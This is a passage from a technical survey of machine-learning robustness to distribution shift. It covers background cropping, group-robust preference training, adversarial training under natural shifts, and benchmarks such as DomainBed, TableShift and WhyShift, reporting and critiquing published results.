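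The methods based on explanations generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation improved accuracy most consistently. This method changes an image just enough to reverse the network's prediction. If the change affects only something irrelevant, such as the background, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its correct label. It is the only one of the five methods that needs no group labels. Delzer and Bender ran every test of the other four twice, once with true group labels and once with labels from an automated tool that clusters images by which pixels influenced the prediction. The tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Choosing settings was also unreliable because the validation data had too few minority examples.

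The ranking warrants caution for two reasons. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that already had the bias, although group DRO normally guides training from the start. Bender also led the 2023 work that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation. These objections apply less to the problem with validation data, because it affects every method whose settings depend on worst-group accuracy.

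### Removing the background from the image

If the spurious feature is in the background, one can try to remove it before classification. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) does this with two pretrained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how much attention to give each one. The smaller transformer finds the patches with the most attention, and the method crops the image around them. The larger one turns the crops into features for a logistic regression. Training requires no group labels.

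The small and large models have different roles because, in transformers trained without labels, the smaller models were usually better at finding the main object. In one family, the smallest model put 76.7% of its attention inside the box around the bird in Waterbirds images, compared with 57.7% for a model about 320 times as large. The large models still produced better features for classification.

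Cropping raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.7% to 80.4% with the small transformer alone, and from 92.8% to 95.3% when a large one supplied the features. Last-layer retraining with the same large transformer and group labels reached 96.4%. Cropping also raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 64.5% for an image-and-text model not trained on Waterbirds.

The 92.8% comes from an ordinary logistic regression on whole images, without any correction for the background, yet it is higher than group DRO's best original result of 91.4% with ResNet-50. Better pretrained features can therefore matter as much as a robust training method, and comparisons between methods are informative only if they use the same network.

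Cropping can also remove useful information. On a test with eight kinds of animals in unfamiliar surroundings, it lowered the large transformer's accuracy on the worst class from 75.9% to 70.8%. Cropping can't help when the spurious feature is part of the object or affects the whole image, as the style of a chest X-ray does.

### Preference training of language models

Group-robust training also applies to language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. It minimises an average loss, so it can neglect uncommon types of prompts or preferences. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, replace the average with a worst case over three kinds of change:

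- the proportions of the groups, with weights that update as in group DRO;
- the prompts within each group, which the algorithm perturbs as vectors of numbers rather than as words;
- the preferences themselves, with up to a fraction ρ of the labels reversed.

The worst case over reversed labels has a simple formula. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, compared with the model before training. The loss becomes

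log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ · max(m, 0)

With ρ = 0, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training pushes confidence up without limit. For ρ between 0 and 1/2, the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 4.6 for ρ = 0.01 and 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. At that margin, confidence in the recorded preference is 1 − ρ, or 99% and 95% in these two cases.

Jian and Yang tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows how accurately the model identified the preferred response in its worst-performing group, first when only the group proportions changed and then when prompts and preferences changed as well.

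| Training | Group proportions change | All three change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.15% | 76.40% |
| Robust to group proportions only | 76.76% | 76.11% |
| Robust to prompts only | 80.43% | 79.65% |
| Robust to preferences only | 77.98% | 76.11% |
| Robust to all three | 81.65% | 79.94% |

The full method gained 5.5 points over DPO when group proportions changed and 3.5 points when everything changed. Most of the gain came from perturbing the prompts. Reweighting the groups did little by itself, even when only group proportions changed. With a second model of 1 billion parameters, reweighting alone was again within half a point of DPO in both tests. A single Wasserstein ball around all the preference data, without groups, reached 78.90% and 78.76% on the smaller model, so the hierarchical structure added less than the full gain over DPO.

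An algorithm found these groups by clustering similar prompts and responses, and Jian and Yang simulated the change in preferences by mixing two reward functions. The results therefore don't show how well the method would serve groups of people who disagree about which response is better.

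## Whether training on adversarial examples helps under natural shifts

Unlike group DRO, adversarial training needs no groups or environments, only a limit on how far each input may move. Researchers developed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gives the wrong answer. The standard version, from a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, is

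minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of loss(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The training loop is close to that of Sinha and colleagues, except that it limits each perturbation δᵢ to a fixed budget r instead of penalizing its size. The budget caps the sum of the absolute changes under the ℓ1 norm, the Euclidean distance under ℓ2, and the largest change to any single input under ℓ∞.

Stability training, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses random noise instead of an attack:

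minimise over f: average of { loss(f(x), y) + α · D(f(x), f(x + noise)) }

D measures how much the output changes. The label doesn't appear in this second term, so a steady output lowers it even when the output is wrong. If the predictor is linear, b·x, D is the squared difference, and every input has noise of variance σ², the term is ασ²‖b‖², so stability training is the same as ridge regression. In the worked example with ασ² = 1, stability training gives 0.29S + 0.43V, which relies more on V than on S. Its error at k = −1 is 3.53, compared with 3.5 for ERM.

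Both methods perturb each example separately, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average cost of movement and lets a few examples move a long way. Linear regression shows the difference exactly. If the residuals are normally distributed, the pointwise worst case is

MSE + 2√(2/π) · r · √MSE · ‖b‖ + r²‖b‖²

as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. With the ℓ2 norm and r² = ρ, this differs from the Wasserstein formula only by the factor √(2/π), about 0.8, in the middle term. The pointwise worst case is lower because it can't take movement from well-fitted examples and spend it on badly fitted ones. For the ERM predictor in the worked example, it is 1.80 at r = 1, compared with 2 for the Wasserstein ball.

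The difference is larger for the shifts a method can cover. Changing k moves V by |k − 1| · |Y|, and Y has no upper limit, so no finite r covers even a slight change in k. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues likewise say that pointwise training protects against local perturbations but not global shifts. The guarantee rarely covers a natural shift, so any benefit under one has to come from what the network learns.

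### Gains on corrupted images and unfamiliar text

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, argue that such benefits should be common. They prove that if moving every training input by up to 2r changes the average loss by at most κ, then the loss on any distribution reachable by moves of up to r exceeds the training loss by at most κ plus a sampling term. That term is at least

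M · √((2d)^(1 + 2D/r²) · log 2 / n)

where M is the largest possible loss, d the number of inputs, and D the largest ℓ1 distance between two inputs.

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, the sampling term alone exceeds M unless r² is more than about 7D. Under the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, r can't usefully exceed 1, while D is at least in the hundreds. So the theorem gives a reason to expect some transfer, but no usable guarantee for images. Yi and colleagues also say that their bounds don't apply to distant shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons.

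Their experiments are more informative. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption to the test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the highest severity.

| Test images | Ordinary training | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 34.8 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
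| Defocus blur | 59.9 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Fog | 67.0 | 51.1 | 41.0 |
| Changed contrast | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 57.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 |

The average gain is large, but so are the losses on fog and contrast. Noise consists of many small, separate changes to pixels, much like the perturbations in training, whereas fog and contrast change the whole image together. As the training budget grew, accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell, because the network became less accurate on clean images.

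On ImageNet-C, the corresponding test for ImageNet, Yi and colleagues report that ℓ2 training raised average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3% and improved it for every kind of corruption. This gain is harder to interpret because part of it may come from a weak baseline. The ordinary network kept only 20% of its clean accuracy on the corrupted images, while both adversarially trained networks kept about 49%. But when Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, they found that this proportion was roughly constant.

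Yi and colleagues also tested adversarial training on BERT, a language model, by perturbing the vectors that represent words. With ℓ2 adversarial training on short expert film reviews, accuracy on long reviews by the public rose from 90.1% to 91.5%. In the opposite direction, it rose from 87.0% to 88.5%. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human scores rose from 62.1% to 67.7% when a model trained on headlines was tested on other news text, but fell slightly when a model trained on video captions was tested on image captions.

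Adversarial training before fine-tuning had a smaller effect. With ordinary fine-tuning, starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet network instead of an ordinary one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about one percentage point.

### Why it can increase reliance on unstable features

Corruptions leave the background in place, so these tests can't show whether a network relies on it. Moayeri and colleagues first study this question in linear regression. They assume that the target depends only on the stable features, which they call core features, and that the unstable features are correlated with these. With enough data, ERM then gives the unstable features no weight, but adversarial training can give them some.

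An example with one feature of each kind, S and V, shows why. Suppose the correct coefficient of S is 1 and V is positively correlated with S. The penalty in the worst-case formula shrinks the coefficient of S to some a < 1, which leaves an error of (1 − a)S. Because V is correlated with S, the predictor can use V to reduce part of that error. Whether this lowers the worst-case loss depends on how much using V adds to the penalty, which differs between attack norms.

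| Attack norm | Penalty depends on | When V receives weight |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | The largest coefficient | Whenever V is correlated with S |
| ℓ2 | The root of the sum of squares | Whenever V is correlated with S |
| ℓ∞ | The sum of absolute coefficients | Only if Cov(S, V) exceeds Var(S) |

Under an ℓ1 attack, a small coefficient on V doesn't let the attacker shift the prediction any further, as long as S has the larger coefficient. Under an ℓ2 attack, the extra shift is negligible while V's coefficient is small. In both cases, the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can perturb every feature by the full amount, so spreading the prediction over more features offers no such protection. V is then useful only if its scale is large enough. With a correlation of 0.5, its standard deviation has to be more than twice that of S.

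Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with several features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, models relied more on the unstable features as the attack budget grew. For large ℓ1 budgets, the unstable features' share of the squared coefficients approached their share of all features, so with four stable and four unstable features, each group's share would approach half. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the unstable features mattered only after the researchers increased those features' scale. When they randomly changed the correlations to simulate a shift, models that could use every feature deteriorated more than models restricted to the stable ones.

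Like SAL, the theory assumes that stable and unstable features are separate inputs, so the argument depends largely on the image experiments. Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary networks with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, using five budgets for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The ImageNet-9 test swaps the backgrounds of photographs and measures how much accuracy falls when the new background comes from a random class instead of the correct one. Nine of the ten networks trained on ℓ2 adversarial examples, and five of the ten trained on ℓ∞ ones, had a larger fall than the ordinarily trained networks. For ResNet-50, the fall was 18.9% of the original accuracy with the largest ℓ2 budget and 9.7% with ordinary training.

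On Waterbirds, the researchers froze each network and trained only a new last layer. The gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than for the ordinary network in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. Because the last layer was new, the larger gap could come from features that describe the bird less well, the background better, or both. In each case, the classifier depends more on the background.

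Evidence is weaker from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller proportion of their ImageNet accuracy there, but they were also less accurate on ImageNet. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% after ordinary training and 56.1% after adversarial training with the largest ℓ2 budget. If accuracy on the two datasets follows a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin, a less accurate network can keep a smaller proportion without relying more on the background.

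The ℓ∞ results also don't completely fit the theory from Moayeri and colleagues. In some tests with wider networks, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds. The theory can explain why such training might ignore an unstable feature, but not why it would make a model rely on that feature less than ordinary training does.

Even large perturbation budgets offer little protection against a new background, partly because a new background can change an image by far more than those budgets allow. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. If a new background changes half of them by 0.3 each, the ℓ2 distance is about 82, more than 16 times the largest budget in these experiments.

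A spurious feature can make a network look more robust to adversarial attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to, and kept this link in the test data. Strengthening the link raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised accuracy on images that were not attacked. High accuracy under attack is therefore not evidence that a network has learned stable features when the test data resemble the training data.

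### Whether robustness to attack survives a shift

Methods for natural shifts provide almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (2023), Zou and Liu trained networks on several environments from each of five image datasets and attacked them in an unseen environment. ERM and V-REx both averaged 1.4% accuracy under attack, and no other standard method with results on all five datasets exceeded 3%. Adversarial training on the same environments reached 53.2%.

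Results varied widely around that average. Accuracy under attack was 93.4% on rotated digits but only 30.2% on OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in different visual styles. On Colored MNIST, which has two classes, it was 51.6%, barely better than guessing. Zou and Liu also tried to make the network's features similar across environments while training against attacks, but this raised the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

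Accuracy also depended on how far the test environment was from the training environments. The digits were rotated by 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15, and each test used one angle left out of training. With the second method, accuracy under attack was above 95% for the two middle angles but 90.8% and 89.0% for the two extremes, where the network had to extrapolate.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of attack robustness on a larger scale. They tested 706 models on 23 image shifts, such as new photographs and corruptions, and on six attacks that differed from those in training. The table gives the average fall in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, and an estimated ceiling for future models.

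| Training data and attack | Fall under image shifts | Fall under new attacks | Ceiling under image shifts | Ceiling under new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

Li and colleagues found that under most image shifts, a model's robustness rises almost linearly with its robustness on familiar images. They estimated the ceiling on robustness under each shift by extending this line to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on familiar images. This is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 model in their ℓ∞ table resisted 70.7% of attacks, and on several shifts the line fits the strongest models less well. The ceilings show how little robustness under shift existing methods would gain by improving further on familiar images, but a new kind of method could exceed them.

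They also conclude that improving robustness on familiar images brings diminishing returns under shift, because more robust models lose more percentage points. In their CIFAR-10 table, averaged over both kinds of shift, the top model fell from 70.7% to 40.1% and the bottom one from 43.3% to 25.0%. But these two models lost similar shares of their robustness, about 43% and 42%.

Some methods depart from the trend. One model ranked 70th on familiar images and attacks but third under shifts, because it resisted new attacks unusually well. Another lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Combining adversarial training with REx, with each attack treated as an environment, gave 26.2% accuracy under attack on shifted images, below the 30.2% from ordinary ℓ∞ training. REx was equalising losses across attacks, and the differences between attacks contain no information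 about how the images might change.

### Large pretrained models

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones on the same datasets and finds that the newest robust models have narrowed the accuracy gap. The gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

This loss of accuracy matters because ordinary accuracy helps predict performance under shift. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared several popular robustness measures, all computed on data like the training set. Ordinary classification error was the best predictor of error under natural shifts. But on some tasks, models with different ordinary accuracy all did very badly on shifted data.

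Large pretrained models can become robust to natural shifts without adversarial training. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, is the best-known example. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites work by Fang and colleagues that attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data. Varied data can show the same object against many backgrounds, a change that small pixel perturbations can't produce.

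In language models, adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness aren't consistently correlated. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found roughly no correlation for LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, a negative one for the 13-billion version, and a positive one for Mixtral 8x7B. It tested only three models, all now old, with two architectures, so its results can't separate the effect of size from that of design. But the fact that the correlation changed sign is a reason to measure both kinds of robustness rather than infer one from the other.

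### Matching the perturbation to the shift

Adversarial training can use changes other than independent pixel perturbations. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start with data from a single source and repeatedly add examples that are hard for the current model. They limit the distance in the network's feature space, so an added image can differ from the original in many pixels while its features stay close. They report better performance on a range of unfamiliar test sets for recognising digits and labelling each part of a scene. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) applies adversarial augmentation to three-dimensional data, for uses such as autonomous driving, without data from the new conditions.

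Results from Li and colleagues allow a rough comparison of different perturbations on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy on shifted images is above or below what a linear trend across models predicts from ordinary accuracy.

| Perturbation in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Difference from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (ℓ∞) | 83.4% | 64.6% | −1.1 |
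| Colours | 93.4% | 78.0% | +2.8 |
| Small spatial distortions | 86.2% | 66.8% | −1.6 |
| Changes limited by perceptual similarity | 71.6% | 57.1% | +2.3 |

The ℓ∞ network was a ResNet-18 and the others were ResNet-50s, so their raw accuracies aren't directly comparable. Even the largest gain over the trend was modest. CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted images, had 83.5% accuracy on shifted images, 5.4 points above the trend, but it resisted almost no attacks. Training on colour changes also gave much less resistance to pixel attacks than ℓ∞ training, with 8.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack compared with 49.4%.

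In the worked example, protecting S from perturbation works for pointwise training, as it did for the Wasserstein ball. If training perturbs only V, it returns the stable predictor S once r is at least √(π/2), or about 1.25. If the same ℓ2 budget covers both features instead, training returns about 0.17S + 0.30V, with an error of 3.05 at k = −1. Perturbing only V succeeds, even though no finite budget contains the shift, because it removes V from the predictor. Unlike SAL, it relies on the user to identify V as the unstable feature.

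Training on small pixel perturbations is therefore a reasonable choice for sensor noise or blur, provided the perturbations are small enough that accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fall too much. It is a poor choice for fog or low contrast, and training on ℓ2 perturbations can make a network more vulnerable to a change of background. If the background is likely to change, it makes more sense to vary or remove it, as counterfactual knowledge distillation and cropping do. If an attacker is also a concern, the network still needs adversarial training, and its developers should test it under attack on both shifted and familiar images.

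## Benchmarks and how far their gains can be trusted

Developers usually choose the tests on which they report a gain, and they may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Shared benchmarks reduce these problems by fixing the data and, in some cases, the rules for tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which holds out one environment of an image dataset and trains on the others. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of shifts from real applications, and SubpopBench (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers changes in the make-up of groups.

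Two other benchmarks use tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. WhyShift comes from the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that Y|X shifts were the most common kind in tabular data. Jiashuo Liu, the study's lead author, had also led the work on SAL.

| Benchmark | What shifts | How models are scored | What the first study found |
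|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Style, location, rotation or colour in seven image datasets | Average accuracy on each hidden environment in turn | No method beat ERM by more than one point |
| WILDS | Hospital, camera, region, user and more, in ten datasets | A measure for each dataset, such as accuracy in the worst region | Specialised methods rarely beat ERM, and large gaps remained |
| SubpopBench | Proportions of classes and attributes in twelve image, text and medical datasets | Mainly worst-group accuracy | Methods helped with spurious correlations and rare classes, but not with rare or unseen attributes |
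| TableShift | Region, school, type of insurance and others, in 15 tasks | Accuracy in training conditions and under the shift | No method consistently beat standard tree-based models |
| WhyShift | Mostly state, city or year, in five datasets | Accuracy in the new place, and how much of the fall is due to a Y\|X shift | Y\|X shifts dominated, and the ranking of methods changed with the shift |

These findings still largely held in 2025, when Reddy and colleagues wrote that carefully selected ERM models often rival specialised methods on real data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revision of the WhyShift study last updated in August 2025, found robust methods no better than ordinary ones.

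### Choosing among trained models

Every method has settings to choose, such as the radius in DRO or the penalty weight in IRM. The natural way to choose them is to try several values and keep the model that does best on validation data, but the result depends on where those data come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete, and they compare three rules:

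- **Training-like data.** Hold back some examples from every training environment, pool them, and keep the most accurate model. This assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- **One environment left out.** Train without each environment in turn, average the accuracy on the missing ones, and retrain on all of them with the best settings. This assumes that the new environment will differ from the training environments about as much as they differ from one another.
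- **Test-like data.** Keep the model that is most accurate on examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, because in practice those examples are unavailable. They include it as a reference, and allow each method only 20 looks at the data.

In the worked example, the validation rule can determine which predictor does better. Suppose 90% of the data come from k = 1 and 10% from k = −1. On pooled validation data, the ERM predictor has an error of 0.73, compared with 1 for the stable predictor S. If the two environments count equally, the ERM predictor's error is 1.42, so S has the lower error. S also does better when one environment is left out, because a predictor fitted to either environment alone has an error of 3.5 in the other.

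DomainBed's results show the same sensitivity. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The best rivals were CORAL and MMD, which are designed to give the network's features a similar distribution in every environment.

| Validation data | ERM, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-like | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
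| One environment left out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-like | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

With test-like data, IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST. With training-like data, it has no lead at all. A careless comparison that tuned IRM on test-like data and ERM on training-like data would have reported a lead of 18 points. (These figures average over all the environments, each hidden in turn, so they are not comparable with results for the reversed environment alone.)

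IRM's overall average with test-like data, 69.2%, is also slightly above ERM's, but that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages about 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

Many methods for datasets like Waterbirds train without group labels but still use them to choose settings, by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This gives the methods information about the correlation that will fail, so a fair comparison has to give ERM the same validation set. Yang and colleagues found that choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well on SubpopBench.

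As a compromise, many WILDS datasets include validation data from environments that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. A developer can, for example, tune a model on data from one unfamiliar hospital and report results on another. This is realistic only if the eventual user also has labelled data from an additional hospital.

### Why ordinary training did so well

ERM in DomainBed also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in different styles, it reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5%.

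They suggest several reasons. Most earlier work on PACS had used ResNet-18, a smaller network than their ResNet-50. They also tuned carefully and varied the training images with random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. If such a change removes an unstable feature, ERM can no longer rely on it. The result shows that some earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak version of ERM. It doesn't refute the earlier papers, because specialised methods might benefit from the same techniques.

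Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made a thorough comparison. They trained 45,900 networks, with 20 random choices of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times. CORAL's 0.2-point lead with training-like data is the best result among eight rivals, so chance alone could have produced it.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may underestimate specialised methods. If the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, model selection will favour models that use it and may reject a better one. The results on Colored MNIST support this objection. But when models are selected on test-like data, which removes the problem, the best rival method beats ERM by only half a point across all seven datasets. Model selection therefore seems to hide large gains mainly where a correlation reverses.

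Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on hidden confounders. Suppose that in each of two equally large environments, Y rises by 1 when an input X rises by 1, and X has variance 1. An unrecorded variable affects both X and Y, so X averages 0 and Y averages 6 in the first environment, while X averages 4 and Y averages 2 in the second. A straight line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of −0.6, the wrong sign. Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, V-REx and group DRO made much the same mistake as ERM in a similar simulation.

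In their simulation, linear regression recovered the correct direction when they added summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and quantiles of X. Adding another input that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions more. On this account, ERM performs about as well as competing methods because none of them supplies the information missing from the data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether their datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests.

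### Tabular data and the limits of accuracy

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on TableShift, tuning each for 100 rounds per task on data resembling the training data. The baselines included XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. For each task, they divided each method's accuracy under the shift by the highest accuracy any method achieved. CatBoost averaged 99.4%, compared with 96.4% for XGBoost and LightGBM, 93.2% for DRO with divergence-based sets, 91.0% for IRM and 87.6% for V-REx.

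This result is more striking given how Gardner and colleagues chose the shifts. Where a task had no obvious way to divide the data, they looked for the division that most reduced the accuracy of tree-based baselines, which should, if anything, have favoured the other methods.

On many tasks the leading methods score almost the same. One task is to predict unemployment for people whose level of education differs from that of the training group. The best accuracies under this shift were 0.961 for DRO, 0.960 for LightGBM and 0.962 for CatBoost, each with a margin of error of about 0.001. Only 5.2% of the test group were unemployed, so a model that always predicted "employed" would score 0.948, the same as IRM.

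Several other tasks have the same weakness. On predicting sepsis in hospital patients, 11 of the 12 methods scored 92.5%, the same as a model that never predicts sepsis. On predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, all 12 scored 92.0%, again the same as a model that always gives one answer. Accuracy can't rank methods on such tasks. Worst-class accuracy would be more informative, since a model that always gives one answer scores zero on it.

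Constant answers also help explain one of Gardner and colleagues' central findings, that accuracy falls more where the frequency of the label changes more, with a correlation of about 0.7. In TableShift, the sepsis rate rises from 1.2% to 7.5%, so a model that never predicts sepsis loses 6.3 points of accuracy even if the relationship between the inputs and the label stays the same.

In predicting high blood pressure, DRO scored 59.8% in training conditions and 41.6% under the shift, which again is what a model would score by always giving the same answer. LightGBM scored 67.8% and 63.4%. DRO's result could be due to over-pessimism or to a failure of training.

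Gardner and colleagues conclude that robust methods tend to narrow the gap between accuracy in training conditions and accuracy under the shift by lowering the first rather than raising the second. However, their averages cover different tasks for different methods. The averages for ordinary networks and trees include a task on students' answers, where accuracy fell by about 35 points. Group DRO, IRM and V-REx were not run on that task because it has more than 700 training environments. The next table shows averages recalculated from the published results for the nine tasks that all six methods completed.

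| Method | Training conditions | Under the shift | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| DRO | 83.3% | 79.4% | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |
| V-REx | 78.6% | 72.0% | 6.6 |

Most of the apparent narrowing of the gap disappears when the methods are compared on equal terms. DRO and group DRO perform about as well as the ordinary network they are based on, and IRM and V-REx do worse on both measures. Gardner and colleagues also combined group DRO with three stronger networks on five tasks and found little or no evidence that it reduced the gap.

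### Separating the two kinds of shift

WhyShift attributes part of each fall in accuracy to a change in the inputs and part to a change in how the outcome depends on them (a Y|X shift). The two usually occur together, so WhyShift separates them by comparing the training and test data on a shared distribution of inputs, which gives high weight only to inputs that are common in both. If an input has density p in the training data and q in the test data, its density in the shared distribution is proportional to pq/(p + q).

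Suppose 80% of the people in the training data are young and 20% are older, and the proportions are reversed in the test data. The shared distribution then contains equal numbers of each. If a model errs on 10% of young people and 30% of older people in the training data, its error is 14% there and 20% on the shared distribution. Now suppose that in the test data its error on older people rises to 50%, while its error on young people stays at 10%. At these rates, its error on the shared distribution is 30%, and this rise of 10 points is the Y|X part. Its error on the test data is 42%, which is 28 points higher than on the training data. The other 18 points come from the change in age proportions.

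Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of places in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, the Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the fall, although their introduction puts the figure at 80%. They examined seven settings in detail, the last of which is an artificial change in age. The R² in the last column measures how closely the models' accuracies in the two places follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

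| Task and shift | Fall in points | Share due to Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
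| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

TableShift appears to contradict this, because Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that changes in the inputs drive much of the fall that label frequencies don't explain. Their evidence is weak. Their measure of Y|X shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs, can't detect such a change because it compares a trained network's internal activity on the two sets of inputs without using the test labels. It also correlates at 0.99 with their measure of input shift, but two hospital tasks with much larger values than the rest largely determine this figure.

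The prevalence of Y|X shifts did not give DRO an advantage, although researchers often propose DRO for such shifts. In WhyShift, its accuracy varied widely with its settings. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* found that the type of model and the choice of settings affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius. An average gain from a new uncertainty set is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline uses the same type of model and was tuned as much.

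WhyShift also casts doubt on older tabular tests. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group, then compared its performance on the smallest group with that of the best model for that group. The difference was small on Adult, one of the datasets in SAL's own tests, so a model can do well across Adult's demographic groups without handling much Y|X shift.

Knowing where the relation has changed can help developers decide which new data to collect. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each place's labels, weighting the data to match the shared inputs. They then used a shallow decision tree to find the people the two models disagreed about most, who were mainly college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education. A developer with a limited budget could collect new labels for that group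 first.

### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

If models that do better in training conditions also do better elsewhere, developers can simply improve ordinary accuracy. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found a strong linear relation of this kind, mostly in image classification, and called it "accuracy on the line". Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 in TableShift.

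That figure pools all 15 tasks. Some tasks are easy for every model in both conditions and others are hard in both, which creates a correlation even if ordinary accuracy doesn't help choose between models for a particular task. The R² values in WhyShift each cover one task and one shift, so they are more relevant to that choice. The relation was strong when the inputs changed and much weaker under most Y|X shifts, and it was almost absent for road accidents.

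However, the share of the fall due to a Y|X shift doesn't fully explain the differences in R², because the taxi data had the largest share but a higher R² than four of the other settings.

In the worked example, the ERM predictor has half the error of S in training but 3.5 times as much at k = −1. Similarly, on Waterbirds, relying more on the background can raise average accuracy but lower accuracy for birds in unusual places. Ordinary accuracy is a sensible guide when models differ mainly in how well they have learned the stable relation, but it can mislead when they differ in how much they use an unstable one.

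### A few labels from the new place

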